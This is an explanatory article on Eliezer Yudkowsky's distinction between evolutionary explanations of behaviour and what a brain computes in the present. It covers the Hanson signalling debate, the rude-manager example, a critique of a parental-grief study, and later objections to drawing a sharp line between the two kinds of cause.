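# Yudkowsky's evolutionary-cognitive boundary: why a trait evolved and what an agent wants

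## The difference between why a trait evolved and what an agent wants

The evolutionary-cognitive boundary is the distinction between explaining behaviour by what natural selection did in the past and explaining it by what a brain computes in the present. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, named it on 12 February 2009 in a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. For example, someone takes a second scoop of ice cream because the first one tasted good and they want more. The evolutionary explanation is that humans like sugar and fat because those foods were scarce for their ancestors, and the ancestors who sought them out had more surviving children. Both explanations are correct, but the wish for more ice cream is in the eater's mind, while the ancestors' reproductive success is not, even unconsciously.

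Yudkowsky thought that people confuse why a trait evolved with what an agent wants, especially when they claim that someone does one thing "to signal" another. He thought the confusion mattered in practice because the two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions about what people will do when their circumstances change.

### Selection, adaptations and two kinds of cause

Natural selection works through differences in reproduction. In their primer *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993), the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found the field, ask the reader to imagine an ancestral human whose neural circuits made dung smell sweet, and another whose circuits made it repellent. The dung-eater fell ill more often, had less energy for finding food and mates, and left fewer children. Children tend to have circuits like their parents', so dung-eaters became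 rarer with each generation until there were none, without anyone needing to want descendants or know anything about disease.

Disgust at dung is an adaptation, a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. Fitness here means spreading genes, not living long. Cosmides and Tooby note that a circuit that led mothers to risk death for their children could spread even though it shortened the average life of the people who had it. Biologists speak of inclusive genetic fitness because relatives share genes, so an organism's traits can spread its genes through a sister's offspring as well as its own. Not everything people do is an adaptation. Surfing, for example, is a by-product of the sense of balance that human ancestors needed for walking on two legs.

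In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew the standard distinction between "proximate" explanations, which give immediate causes such as the physiology behind a behaviour, and "ultimate" ones, which give evolutionary causes such as natural selection. Mayr held that the two answer different questions and do not compete (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, 2011). He described ultimate causes as "causes that have a history" (quoted in *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, The Philosophers' Magazine). In 1963, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops in the individual, what survival value it has, and how it evolved. Yudkowsky needs only Mayr's two-way division for his argument, though he came to think its terms were too weak.

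Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1992 that organisms run the mechanisms that worked for their ancestors, whether or not those mechanisms still work. On this view, a creature shaped by selection for fitness need not aim at fitness. Yudkowsky adopted their term for such a creature, "adaptation-executer", and made it the theme of his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*.

The essay's main example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat, the scarcest and most valuable foods. Calories are now cheap in rich countries, and too many of them do harm, while bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied in plenty. People's tastes have not shifted to match, as they would have if people were fitness-maximisers. A person on a diet of cheeseburgers would then start to find lettuce delicious. Yudkowsky says that nobody who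 was deliberately maximising their genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

Time is part of the reason. Cosmides and Tooby date the beginnings of agriculture to about 10,000 years ago, and they think even fairly simple changes to a neural circuit can take tens of thousands of years. This is why they say modern skulls house "a stone age mind".

### From the purpose of anger to the purpose of the angry

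People who accept this about taste buds can still misunderstand emotions. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutionary Psychology*, also on Read the Sequences, uses anger as an example. Anger exists in humans because angry ancestors had more children. People often protest that when someone punches them in the nose, they are not subconsciously trying to have children. They are right about their own minds, but they mistakenly think the evolutionary account implies otherwise.

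Yudkowsky describes the mistake as a slide through three statements:

- The evolutionary purpose of anger is to increase inclusive genetic fitness.
- The purpose of anger is reproduction.
- The cognitive purpose of anger is reproduction.

Dropping the word "evolutionary" is harmless shorthand among people who remember that it was there. Someone who has forgotten it may then put "cognitive" in its place. This also looks like a small change, but it turns a fact about ancestors into a claim about what an angry person wants.

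Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a toaster. Someone who tries to cram a whole loaf into a toaster does not expect it to reshape itself so it can keep making toast. The designer intended it to make toast, but the toaster does not have that intention. Hardly anyone gets this wrong, because a toaster has no mind, so nobody is tempted to credit it with goals. Humans are harder to think about because they are products of selection and also have purposes of their own. Yudkowsky likens the difficulty to naming the ink colour of the printed word "blue", which is harder than doing so for "wind" because the meaning of "blue" interferes.

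The comparison is limited because evolution is not a designer and never had an intention. In the designer's place is a long record of who reproduced and who did not, which is why Yudkowsky says that cognitive causes are "made of neurons" and evolutionary causes are "made of ancestors". He separates four things that "the cause of anger" can mean: a particular outburst, the circuitry that produces outbursts, the genes that build the circuitry, and the ancestral history that explains why those genes are common. The outburst and the circuitry are in the angry person's brain, while the history lies outside the person, even though it explains a good deal about them.

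### The quarrel over signalling

The 2009 post grew out of an argument about prose style. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who then wrote on Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, had said he tends to avoid "emotion, color, flash, stories, vagueness, repetition, rambling, and even eloquence". He took a writer's style as a sign of whether the writer means to inform readers or only to win them over. Yudkowsky answered on 10 February with *Informers and Persuaders*, in which he imagined a world where academics gave no thought to the impression they made. He argued that even those who wanted only to inform would write less formally than real academics do, and might include small stories in their accounts of experiments.

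In the comments around these posts, Yudkowsky brought up Raymond Smullyan, a logician who wrote popular books of puzzles. Yudkowsky argued that Smullyan wrote informally because he wanted readers to understand the puzzles, not just to signal that he had enough status to write that way, and that his status let him get away with it. Hanson replied that humans had evolved tendencies to do what signals high status and, when possible, to believe they were acting for some nobler purpose.

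It is hard to tell whether that reply contradicts Yudkowsky's claim. It could be about the ancestors from whom Smullyan inherited a taste for playful prose, which is compatible with his wanting to be understood, or it could be about his own psychology, in which case it treats that wish as a cover for something else. The word "signal" does not show which is meant, because economists do not use it to describe a motive. Hanson explained in another comment that a visible feature can signal a hidden trait only if the two are correlated, and that in most economic models observers draw roughly reasonable inferences from the signal. Both conditions can hold without the sender having status in mind.

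Yudkowsky at first took Hanson to be talking about psychology. On 11 February he expanded his answer into a separate post, *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which contrasted the habits of two disciplines. Economists, he suggested (while admitting that his experience of them was mostly of Hanson), like to explain a great deal of behaviour with a few simple motives and a lot of clever calculation. Evolutionary psychologists instead try to keep the adaptations they propose simple. If ancestral mates looked for signs of long-term commitment, a simple adaptation would be a mechanism for really being committed. As Yudkowsky put it, "One simple way to signal quality X is by having quality X." A mechanism that produces false commitment, along with a sincere belief that it is real, is more complicated, so anyone who proposes it needs some evidence.

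This is a sound point about where to start, but it cannot show that selection always took the simpler route, and Yudkowsky did not suggest that it had. He thought people probably have a general drive for status and a general tendency to see their own conduct favorably, but he rejected the inference that the virtuous motives therefore do not exist.

Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had misread him. He suspected that they were talking about different levels of causation, and that he was concentrating on "more distal causes" and Yudkowsky on "more proximate causes". He had not meant that people form elaborate mental plans to deceive themselves, and he allowed that Smullyan may well have consciously intended to be understood. Anna Salamon, another participant, was still unsure what Hanson was claiming. She asked whether he meant that informal language was not in fact a sensible way to convey puzzles,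 whatever Smullyan's conscious reasons for using it. Yudkowsky published his post on the evolutionary-cognitive boundary the next day. In it, he apologizes to Hanson for any misunderstanding and proposes a way to prevent future ones.

### Rude managers

The post's main example is the hypothesis that managers behave rudely towards subordinates "to signal their higher status". Yudkowsky points out that this is really two hypotheses.

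According to what we can call the adaptation hypothesis, rudeness to inferiors is itself an evolved response. Ancestors who behaved this way showed their status and did better as a result, so their descendants inherited the tendency. That past connection between rudeness and status shaped the circuit, but nothing in a modern manager's brain connects being rude with gaining status.

On the strategy hypothesis, the manager wants status, and some part of his brain expects rudeness to display it. Yudkowsky takes the desire for status to be a universal adaptation, but on this hypothesis the rudeness itself did not evolve. The manager's brain arrives at it as a means to what he wants. Similarly, in the taste-bud example, the craving for chocolate is inherited, but the plan to go out and buy some is not.

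The two hypotheses lead us to expect different things:

| | Adaptation hypothesis | Strategy hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | People are just as rude when nobody can identify them, or ruder | Rudeness falls off, since an anonymous person gains no status by it |
| Audience | Rudeness varies with cues that mattered to ancestors, such as how many desirable women are watching a high-status man | Rudeness peaks in front of whomever the person most wants to impress |
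| Cultural variation | The form of rudeness is much the same everywhere | The form varies, as clothes and jewellery do, because different slights send different signals in different places |

Yudkowsky spelled out four of these six expectations. The other two, about anonymity under the strategy hypothesis and cultural variation under the adaptation hypothesis, are their natural counterparts. He had no data on managers and did not claim to. He used the example to show that an experiment could distinguish between the two hypotheses.

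The two hypotheses are harder to tell apart on some rows than on others. An audience effect is weak evidence by itself, because both hypotheses allow for one, and the women a man most wants to impress may well be the same women an evolved circuit would respond to. Yudkowsky's description of the adaptation hypothesis says the men are unaware of the effect, but this doesn't help much, since they wouldn't notice a subconscious strategy either. Finding cultural variation would be better evidence than finding none, because rudeness might take the same form everywhere if it works as a signal everywhere.

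Anonymity is a more informative case, because it removes the benefit but leaves the opportunity. But Yudkowsky thinks people might be ruder online because they can indulge an inherited urge without worrying about their reputations. If so, the urge has stayed the same while the restraint has responded to the new situation, and a single rude comment has a cause on each side of the evolutionary-cognitive boundary. Hanson would soon emphasize such mixtures.

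The cleanest test would change only what the managers believe. Suppose they learn that everyone in their firm sees rudeness as a sign of insecurity. If their rudeness is a strategy for showing status, it should decline. If it is an executing adaptation with no link to the desire for status, learning this gives them no status-related reason to stop.

### What gets recomputed

Yudkowsky's general principle behind the example is that if a brain worked something out in the first place, we can expect it to do so again when circumstances change. Selection also responds to circumstances, but only over many generations, so no individual will see it happen.

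One commenter offered an analogy in which a customer only ever asks what 2 + 3 is. An engineer who knows this could build a machine that always prints 5. The engineer has done the arithmetic beforehand, so the machine does none. The engineer could instead build a calculator that actually adds. Both machines give 5 for 2 + 3, but for 11 + 7 the calculator gives 18 and the other machine still prints 5.

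The two machines can't be told apart by their output as long as the question stays the same. Likewise, in the environment where a trait evolved, a human or other creature that executes a well-fitted adaptation may behave exactly like one that cleverly pursues the corresponding goal. Their behavior differs when conditions change, as they have with cheap sugar and the internet.

Most adaptations, however, are more complex than the machine that always prints 5, because evolved circuits take inputs. Hunger rises and falls, and anger depends on who did what to whom. The test of whether behaviour pursues a goal is therefore whether it changes with the agent's expectations about that goal. If responding to any circumstance were enough, nearly all behaviour would count as computed in the present. A circuit for rudeness might respond to a dozen features of a situation but not to whether rudeness will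 raise anyone's standing.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutionary Psychology* illustrates both kinds of response with a story about a man and a woman who meet in a bar. He is attracted to her clear complexion and her figure, which were cues to fertility in the ancestral environment but here are the result of make-up and a bra. She is attracted to his confident manner, which was once a sign that a man could provide for children. Neither wants a child, so they use a condom. Their attraction works as it would have 50,000 years ago, but their plan to prevent a pregnancy is based on modern technology and what they both want. It prevents the very outcome that explains why the attraction evolved. If reproduction had been their goal, even a hidden one, their use of a condom would be hard to explain.

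People keep habits after the reasons for them are gone, and Salamon soon objected that human preferences do not divide neatly into fixed goals and flexible means. The principle is best taken as a guide to what to expect when someone's situation changes, not a guarantee that they will update every thought.

### Unconscious motives

Yudkowsky puts unconscious motives on the cognitive side of his boundary, so it differs from the more familiar one between conscious and unconscious. When he writes that people "expect" rudeness to signal status, he includes expectations they are unaware of. He told Hanson in the comments that conscious and subconscious signalling have much the same structure. The two differ in how far a person can report what is going on and plan for it deliberately, instead of just taking chances as they arise.

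The reason is that an unconscious motive is still something in the brain. Yudkowsky's 2007 example was Stalin, who may have sincerely believed that he was working for the greater good. If power corrupted him anyway, something in his brain must have registered gains and losses of power and made the gains rewarding. A manager's unacknowledged appetite for status would likewise respond to news about status, and someone who understood the brain well enough could in principle find it there.

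Inclusive fitness fails this test in almost everyone. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, a companion essay, no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is a subtler and more recent idea. People who lived before anyone had thought of it cannot have secretly aimed at it, so a claim about a hidden desire for inclusive fitness is almost always a confusion. But people have always been able to notice who defers to whom, so a claim about hidden status-seeking may well be true and needs checking case by case.

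### Better words

Hanson had distinguished distal from proximate causes, but Yudkowsky thought the terms weren't good enough. They sort causes by how far back they lie, which suggests that the difference between an ancestor's reproduction and a manager's ambition is one of distance. But if the manager resolved twenty years ago to get to the top by frightening people, that resolution is a fairly distant cause of this morning's outburst, and it is still a cognitive cause. "Proximate" is also too broad. If rudeness is an executing adaptation, it still has a proximate cause, the circuit that produces it. Calling a cause proximate therefore leaves open whether the manager is after status, which was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky wanted terms that reflect what gets computed, how, and when it will be computed again.

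Hanson was still using the older word in a later conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*, where he recommended "more cynical distal explanations", arguing that they account for more of the details of what people do.

Evolutionary reasoning can help fill in what we don't know about psychology, even though the two kinds of cause are sharply distinct. Yudkowsky calls this "epistemic leakage". Cosmides and Tooby build their research programme on such inferences. A theory about the problems ancestors faced suggests which mental mechanisms to look for, and knowledge of those mechanisms then guides the search for their basis in the brain. In the post on cynicism, Yudkowsky gives the example of an evolutionary psychologist who might suspect that people who love a partner for their mind will find that mind less fascinating once the partner's looks have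 faded. He notes that this is not an experimental result, but something such a psychologist would look for. The evolutionary argument makes the guess worth testing, but the evidence would have to come from couples. The guess also doesn't imply that the original affection was a pretence, only that a further circuit affects when love lasts.

Yudkowsky proposes replacing "people do X to signal Y" with either "People are adapted to do X because it signaled Y" or "People do X because they expect it to signal Y." Much of the difference is in the tense. "Signaled" refers to what happened among ancestors, so the first sentence can be true even if X signals nothing today. "Expect" refers to a living person, who may be mistaken about Y and may stop doing X on finding out. The word "to" in the original sentence covers both meanings. Yudkowsky admitted that he tended to assume the second when he heard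 it, while Hanson often meant the first or did not much care which. After discussing rude managers, Yudkowsky used parents' grief for a child as an example of a trait that only the first sentence describes.

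## Parental grief as a test case

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the evolutionary-cognitive boundary was a 1989 Canadian study by Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang on which children's deaths would grieve a parent most. In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* (2009), he said it separated hidden motives from executing adaptations as cleanly as any experiment he had seen. The study is much weaker evidence than he thought, but part of his conclusion about parents holds up without it.

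### Ranking deaths

The researchers asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons, or two daughters, of different ages had died in a car accident, and to say which death would cause the parent more grief. The ages were one day and 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 and 50 years.

They used Thurstone scaling to turn these choices into a score for each age, based on how often people agreed. If people split evenly between a 10-year-old and a 13-year-old, the two ages get the same score. If 69% choose the 13-year-old, that age scores half a unit higher, and if 84% do, it scores a whole unit higher. The method finds the ten scores that best fit all the pairs. The scores depend on how consistently people rank one death above another, not on how much worse they think it is, so a slight difference that nearly everyone noticed would produce a large gap.

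The researchers then compared the scores with reproductive value, the number of future offspring expected of someone of a given age. Reproductive value rises during childhood because some children die before they can have children of their own. Suppose half of all newborns die before they are 15, and the survivors have four children each on average. A newborn then has a reproductive value of 2, and a 15-year-old has one of 4. After that it falls, as people have their children and have fewer years left to have more. In a rich modern country almost every newborn grows up, so reproductive value rises much less during childhood.

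One set of reproductive values came from British Columbia, and the other from Nancy Howell's 1979 demographic study of the !Kung, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people of the Kalahari in southern Africa. The grief that the Canadian respondents imagined rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then declined. It correlated more strongly with the !Kung values (0.92) than with the Canadian values (0.64), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

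### From failure to update to sincere care

As the rude managers illustrated, Yudkowsky expects a brain to recompute what it worked out for itself. His argument about parents applies this to grief:

1. If grief served a motive about reproductive value, even an unconscious one, its pattern would follow reproductive value under modern conditions.
2. Canadians' imagined grief follows !Kung reproductive value instead.
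3. So grief is "not even subconsciously about reproductive value".
4. So parents care about their children for the children's own sake.

Evolution still explains why such parents exist, but on Yudkowsky's account nothing in a grieving parent's mind refers to it.

The argument holds only if the grief scores fit the !Kung values better than the Canadian ones. A close fit to the !Kung values alone would not be enough, because if the two sets of values were nearly the same, a motive that adjusted to modern conditions would produce that fit too.

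### Ten ages

Yudkowsky gives the number of participants as 221, while a commenter who had read the paper gives it as 436. Either way, each correlation has a sample size of ten, because it compares grief scores with reproductive values at ten ages. More participants would make each grief score more precise but wouldn't add any ages.

Yudkowsky thought 0.92 was the highest correlation he had ever seen in an evolutionary psychology experiment. High correlations are easier to get with these grief scores than with the individual measurements psychologists usually correlate, because the scores pool the answers of hundreds of people, which cancels out most of the random variation. Yudkowsky added in the comments that the correlations were also in the 0.80s and 0.90s when the researchers separated male from female raters and sons from daughters. This gives some reassurance that no single group produced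 the result, but all these correlations use the same ten ages.

With ten points, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung correlation and 0.02 to 0.90 for the Canadian one, so they overlap a good deal. The calculation also treats the ages as independent draws, but the researchers chose them, and a 1-year-old and a 2-year-old are bound to have similar scores. There are therefore fewer than ten separate pieces of information.

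Because both correlations use the same grief scores, their overlapping intervals don't show whether they differ. A proper comparison also requires the correlation between the two sets of reproductive values, which must lie between 0.29 and 0.89 given the correlations of 0.64 and 0.92. By Williams's test, a standard method for comparing correlations that share a variable, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the two sets correlate at about 0.7 or more. Even then, the test is valid only if the points are independent.

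A critic who examined the paper in 2020 raised a more basic problem: quantities that change gradually with age correlate easily. In an invented example, one line rises steadily from 0.5 at birth to 1 at age 10, then falls steadily to zero at 50. A second line does the same but peaks at 17. At the ten ages in the study, the two lines have a correlation of 0.91, although they peak seven years apart.

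The !Kung values fit better than the Canadian ones, but both change gradually, so smoothness does not explain the difference. The two populations differ greatly in how many young children die, so much of the better fit probably comes from people's judgement that a baby's death would grieve a parent less than an older child's. One ordinary explanation for that judgement is that parents have had longer to get to know an older child. Yudkowsky says that selection tuned grief to the future offspring lost with a child, not to what the parents have already put into raising it. During childhood, though, time spent together and reproductive value both rise, so the study's results for those ages fit either explanation. After adolescence, reproductive value and imagined grief both fall while time together keeps increasing. This counts against time together as the whole explanation, but people may also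 think that a 50-year-old has lost less of life than a 13-year-old, or that grown children are less central to their parents' lives.

### Stand-ins for ancestors

Yudkowsky recognized that the !Kung might not be typical of ancestral hunter-gatherers, but the high correlation made him less worried about this. One commenter objected that cattle farmers had pushed the !Kung out of more fertile country, and that the !Kung's diet, mobility, and methods of hunting and gathering had changed. Another wanted the same comparison made with several other hunter-gatherer peoples, which would be a good test. If grief fits most of these peoples better than it fits modern Canadians, the oddities of any one of them matter less.

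The 2020 critic also objected that reproductive value leaves out parenting. Selection acts on parents' fear of losing a child through the behavior it causes, so it matters how much difference their protection makes as well as how many offspring the child can expect. A newborn left alone will die, while a 17-year-old will probably survive. So even a perfectly tuned adaptation might not follow reproductive value very closely. Yudkowsky wondered whether the fit would improve if the researchers accounted for the effort and resources still needed to raise the child to independence.

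Selection may never have tuned grief itself. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who works on the evolution of emotions, argues that selection certainly shaped the mental mechanisms that produce grief, but that nobody knows whether it shaped the capacity for grief directly (Nesse (2005), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*). Grief could be a by-product of attachment, in which case its variation with a child's age would mostly reflect how attached parents are to children of different ages. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks that selection created parental grief from scratch, and he takes this as a reason to find such precise tuning believable. His claim about motives could still hold if grief is a by-product, since a by-product need not have a hidden purpose either.

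### Imagined grief and real grief

The participants were adults in general, judging how a parent would feel. Yudkowsky admits this is a weakness but defends the use of imagined grief. By the time a parent is actually grieving, it is too late to protect the child. The grief parents foresee is what makes them careful, so he expects selection to have acted on it.

This is a reasonable defence of asking parents how much they would dread losing a child of their own. It is less convincing as a defence of asking strangers to rank other people's losses, because they may answer from a shared opinion about which deaths are saddest. The psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found a similar pattern without asking about grief. As Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, reported, they asked people whom they would save if they had medicine for only one of several patients. People favoured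 children over adults and older children over younger ones, with a peak between the ages of 9 and 12. In *Valuing different human lives*, the same researchers found that people treat lives as more equal when judging whom one may harm than when judging whom one should save. Selection might have shaped both grief and this sense of whose life matters most, but the Canadians may have been reporting whose life they thought mattered most when asked about grief.

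Studies of bereaved people avoid this difficulty, and they were feasible. Three years before the study of imagined grief, *When a Child Dies* (Littlefield and Rushton, 1986) used ratings by 263 bereaved parents to test evolutionary predictions about how intensely parents and their families grieve. Yudkowsky guessed that the later study used imagined grief because finding bereaved parents would have been more expensive or meant fewer subjects.

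*Parents' responses to the death of adult children from accidents and cancer* compares parents whose children had mostly died in accidents as young adults with parents whose children had mostly died of cancer in middle age. The cancer group tended to find the loss less painful, and their children's greater age was one of the main differences between the groups. This agrees with the falling part of the grief curve. But the parents in the cancer group were also older, and illness gives families some warning, unlike an accident. The researchers point to changes in the parent-child relationship over the life cycle, and they think the parents in the accident group had been more attached to their children.

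*An evolutionary approach to grief-related rumination*, a later survey of 619 people who had sought help for grief, found that how much people dwelt on a loss varied with the age of the person who died, the type of loss, whether the death was traumatic, and the mourner's own age and gender. The researchers take this as a sign that selection shaped how rumination is regulated. The age of the person who died matters to real mourners, but it could matter for many reasons other than reproductive value.

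Archaeologists have applied the same idea to graves. *Grief and burial in the American southwest* examines the objects buried with the dead at La Ciudad, a Hohokam site, and concludes that grief, reproductive value and the value of a person's labour all influenced what went into a grave. When a young adult died, the community would have lost their work as well as any children they might have had, so the effect of reproductive value cannot be separated from that of labour using the graves.

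The later work supports a loose claim that people mourn the young more than the old, and perhaps older children more than babies. None of it compares real grief with both ancestral and modern reproductive values, which is what Yudkowsky's second premise requires.

### Other things a parent might want

Hanson argued in the comments that the conclusion would not follow even if the statistics had been perfect. If grief has not adjusted to modern fertility, that rules out the extreme in which parents care cleverly about reproductive value, but it does not establish the opposite extreme, in which they care only about the children's "own sake". He also questioned what that phrase means.

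Yudkowsky replied that parents' love may well respond to features of their children without the parents realising it. He would not be surprised if they gave more attention to a child with better prospects, or grieved less for one who was already sick. He denied only that they have a motive, conscious or subconscious, that represents reproductive value. He asked what would count as evidence against such a motive if this experiment did not. Hanson answered that there were still more than two choices.

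Hanson was right about the logic. Parents might want company, care in old age, or a child whose success reflects well on them. These are all motives in Yudkowsky's sense, and a study of reproductive value gives no evidence about them. But Yudkowsky's concession does not commit him to saying that parents have any of these motives. A woman may love a friend partly because he is funny without wanting him only for his jokes. Similarly, a child's age or health can affect how strongly a parent feels without being what the parent wants. "For their own sake" is then a claim about what the parent would accept as a substitute, since a father who wanted his daughter only for support in old age would accept a good pension instead.

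Another commenter proposed that Canadians do calculate reproductive value, but subconsciously, using arithmetic better suited to hunter-gatherers. This challenges the first premise, because a goal can fail to update if the beliefs that serve it are out of date. Yudkowsky could answer that Canadians know that most babies now survive, so a motive that drew on what they know should have changed. This is plausible, but an unconscious process might not have access to everything a person knows.

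A better test would examine how parents respond to news about a particular child, such as learning that their 8-year-old will never be able to have children. If they have a hidden motive about reproductive value, they should dread losing the child much less, even if their estimate of the average 8-year-old's reproductive value is thousands of years out of date. If their feelings come from an adaptation that responds to age and other cues, with no represented goal of having descendants, the news gives them no reason to dread the loss less. Crawford, Salter and Jang varied only the age and sex of the imagined children, so their results do not show how parents would respond to such news.

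Even without the study, Yudkowsky has good reasons to reject the idea that people have a general hidden motive about reproductive value. People could not have aimed at inclusive fitness before anyone had the concept, as he had argued in 2007. A woman of 50 has a reproductive value of about zero, yet her parents would be devastated by her death. Adoptive parents also grieve for children who carry none of their genes.

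Nesse's thought experiment helps answer a more ordinary suspicion, that parents protect their children only to spare themselves pain. He imagines a drug that safely prevents grief, and observes that many people would find a world with such a drug inhuman. If parents wanted only to avoid grief, the drug would satisfy them as well as keeping their child alive. Hardly any parent would accept the drug instead. This is better evidence that parents care about the child than a correlation across ten ages is, but it doesn't rule out other motives.

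### What deserves cynicism

Yudkowsky used the grief study to explain when cynicism is fair. Being cynical about parental love means claiming that it hides something else the parent wants. The evolutionary history of that love cannot be an ulterior motive, because it is not something the parent wants. If it could, he points out, one could equally accuse a supermarket cashier of processing visual information correctly only to maximise her inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced eyesight as well as love, and nobody thinks that makes seeing insincere. He therefore limits his cynicism about ulterior motives to what minds compute.

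Some parental motives still warrant cynicism. A father who pushes his son into medicine so that he can boast about it has an ulterior motive, whatever its evolutionary origin. Parents may also be unfair without an ulterior motive. If they neglect a sickly child because of an inherited response to illness, the neglect is just as bad for the child even though they are not secretly trying to leave descendants.

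In a separate post that month, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected most cynics of wanting to look sophisticated and superior to the naive. One of his examples was people who make a "hash" of evolutionary psychology by assuming that humans have a subconscious motive to promote their inclusive genetic fitness. He compared them with neuroscientists who find brain activity before a reported decision and announce that free will does not exist. He exempted cynics who have realistic ideas for improving matters. He also exempted testable scientific claims about human nature, as long as nobody overstates the experiment's findings to seem hard-headed. He thought Hanson was mainly suspicious of claims that might signal idealism, while he himself was more suspicious of claims that might signal worldliness.

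Yudkowsky's explanation of why people are cynical is a claim about signalling, and he offers no test of it. It also doesn't bear on whether a particular cynical claim is true, since people may say true things to look clever. His advice to stay within the experiment is sound, but it applies to reassuring conclusions as much as to gloomy ones, so he should not have inferred from a correlation between imagined grief and !Kung demography that parents love their children for their own sake.

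## Objections to a sharp line

Hanson agreed that a strategy encoded in the genes differs from one that a brain works out. He would also have split the brain's strategies into conscious and unconscious ones, and he thought clean terms for all three kinds would be useful. But he argued that all three contribute substantially to most actions, and that we often want to discuss what people are doing without knowing how much each contributes. So he also wanted a general term, which he expected people to use more than the specific ones.

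### Mixtures and ignorance

Yudkowsky replied that he would always keep two separate hypotheses in mind instead of a single vague one, however unsure he was which of the two was true. Hanson objected that strongly wanting to tell the difference does not supply evidence of it. Yudkowsky answered that he could keep the hypotheses apart without that evidence.

Yudkowsky is right that a distinction can matter even when we can't tell which side of it a case falls on. A doctor who can't tell whether an infection is viral or bacterial still keeps both possibilities in mind, because antibiotics would help with only one of them. But Hanson was also saying that the causes are mixed, which is different from not knowing which one is at work. If boasting is all habit, it should persist when there is nobody to impress, and if it is all strategy, it should vanish. If it is a mixture, it should shrink. Yudkowsky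 can say that people boast partly because they are adapted to and partly because they expect it to work, but someone then has to estimate how much each contributes.

Yudkowsky could think of only one neutral word, "optimized". Saying that rudeness is "optimized to signal high status" leaves open who or what did the optimizing. He asked how anyone could test such a claim, since it does not even predict whether anonymity makes people ruder. Hanson disliked the word too, because it would provoke complaints that people never exactly optimize anything.

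The neutral claim does predict that in familiar conditions rudeness tends to raise a person's standing, and it competes with other explanations, such as that managers are rude because they are overworked. It is often enough to describe how people behave while their circumstances stay the same, but not to predict what they will do after a change, which was the use Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Fear of heights

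Salamon doubted that human motives can be sorted in the way the boundary seems to require. She imagined an ideal optimizer whose genes would give it permanent goals, such as keeping its children alive, and which would work out everything else as a means to them. It might wear a seat belt, but it would effortlessly drop the habit if it learned that seat belts did no good. Human preferences are less tidy, and even the basic ones change with experience. She suggested that how attractive people find their partner can depend on what others think of the partner's looks.

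Salamon's main example was fear of heights. Humans evolved to acquire this fear easily, but it also responds partly to what a person believes about a particular cliff and to whether they have ever been badly hurt in a fall. For example, a woman who once fell off a ladder might relax a little on a viewing platform when a guide tells her that the railing is sound, but her palms would still sweat. Salamon asked whether such a fear is a basic preference, a means of avoiding harm, or a kind of inherited belief that people feel as an emotion.

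Yudkowsky replied that she was describing "a messiness of the human system", which was not hard to distinguish from the messiness of evolution. If the objection was only that the processes are tangled, this is a good answer. The woman's memory of the ladder, her belief about the railing and the circuit that makes her palms sweat are all in her brain, unlike the ancestors who died in falls. But the case counts against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's rule that brains recompute what they once computed, because her belief about the railing changed in a moment, while the effect of the ladder may take years to fade.

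Salamon accepted that one can sharply distinguish two messy processes, but she argued that a motive may not belong to either of them alone. In a deliberately exaggerated analogy, she divided a person into who they were until thirty seconds ago and who they have been since. The division is sharp, but it may be impossible to say which of the two has the motive for reading her comment. The earlier self passed on a collection of half-finished tendencies, and "wanting to read the comment" summarizes the whole collection. Salamon thought that a motive to avoid heights, or to look honest, might likewise describe evolution and the brain together better than it describes either one, though she admitted that this was less plausible than the case of the two selves.

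Yudkowsky's remark about messiness does not answer this. Nor does his remark that the distinction becomes more natural with expertise, because expertise about the two processes would not settle which of them a motive belongs to. A better answer starts from what a motive is supposed to do. Suppose a man returns extra change, blushes when he exaggerates and keeps small promises. These could be separate tendencies that have in common only that each helped his ancestors' reputations. If so, they will continue even where he knows they make him look like a fraud, whereas if he has a goal of looking honest, he will find other ways to look honest there.

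A real person might do some of each. The claim that he wants to look honest would then be only partly true, even though the line between his brain and his ancestors is still sharp. This matters little for prediction, since we can predict his tendencies one at a time, but it matters more for deciding what deserves cynicism, because Yudkowsky's rule assumes that someone either has an ulterior motive or doesn't. Salamon said she could not see how to use the distinction to divide up "purposes or other targets for cynicism".

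### Learning, culture and feedback

Another commenter thought the line should be softer because the brain has its own evolutionary history within each lifetime, with copying, variation and selection. A boy might form a habit of sulking because it gets him sweets, and thirty years later still sulk in meetings without expecting to gain anything. The habit exists because of its past effects, as an adaptation does, but those effects happened to him and not to his ancestors. It is in his brain, so it falls on the cognitive side of Yudkowsky's line, yet it can outlast its usefulness just as a taste for sugar can. Unlike an adaptation, a habit can disappear within one person's lifetime.

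Selection shapes behaviour, but behaviour also affects selection, a two-way influence that Laland and colleagues call reciprocal causation. Mayr illustrated the two kinds of cause with bird migration, in which the seasons shape the birds without being affected by them. Laland and colleagues argue that such one-way cases are unusual. Peacocks have long tails because peahens preferred them, so the peahens' mate choices, which are proximate causes of their own behaviour, are also part of the ultimate explanation of the tail. Earthworms change the soil they live in, which affects how selection shapes the organs that control their water balance. Human farming created breeding grounds for mosquitoes, which led to selection for resistance to malaria.

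These critics keep Mayr's principle that proximate and ultimate explanations are not rivals, but they reject the idea that an ultimate explanation can never mention proximate processes. Yudkowsky's boundary depends only on the principle they keep. For example, an early farmer's plan to clear a field was a cognitive cause of what that farmer did, and it is also part of the evolutionary history of a descendant who resists malaria, but the descendant does not inherit the plan.
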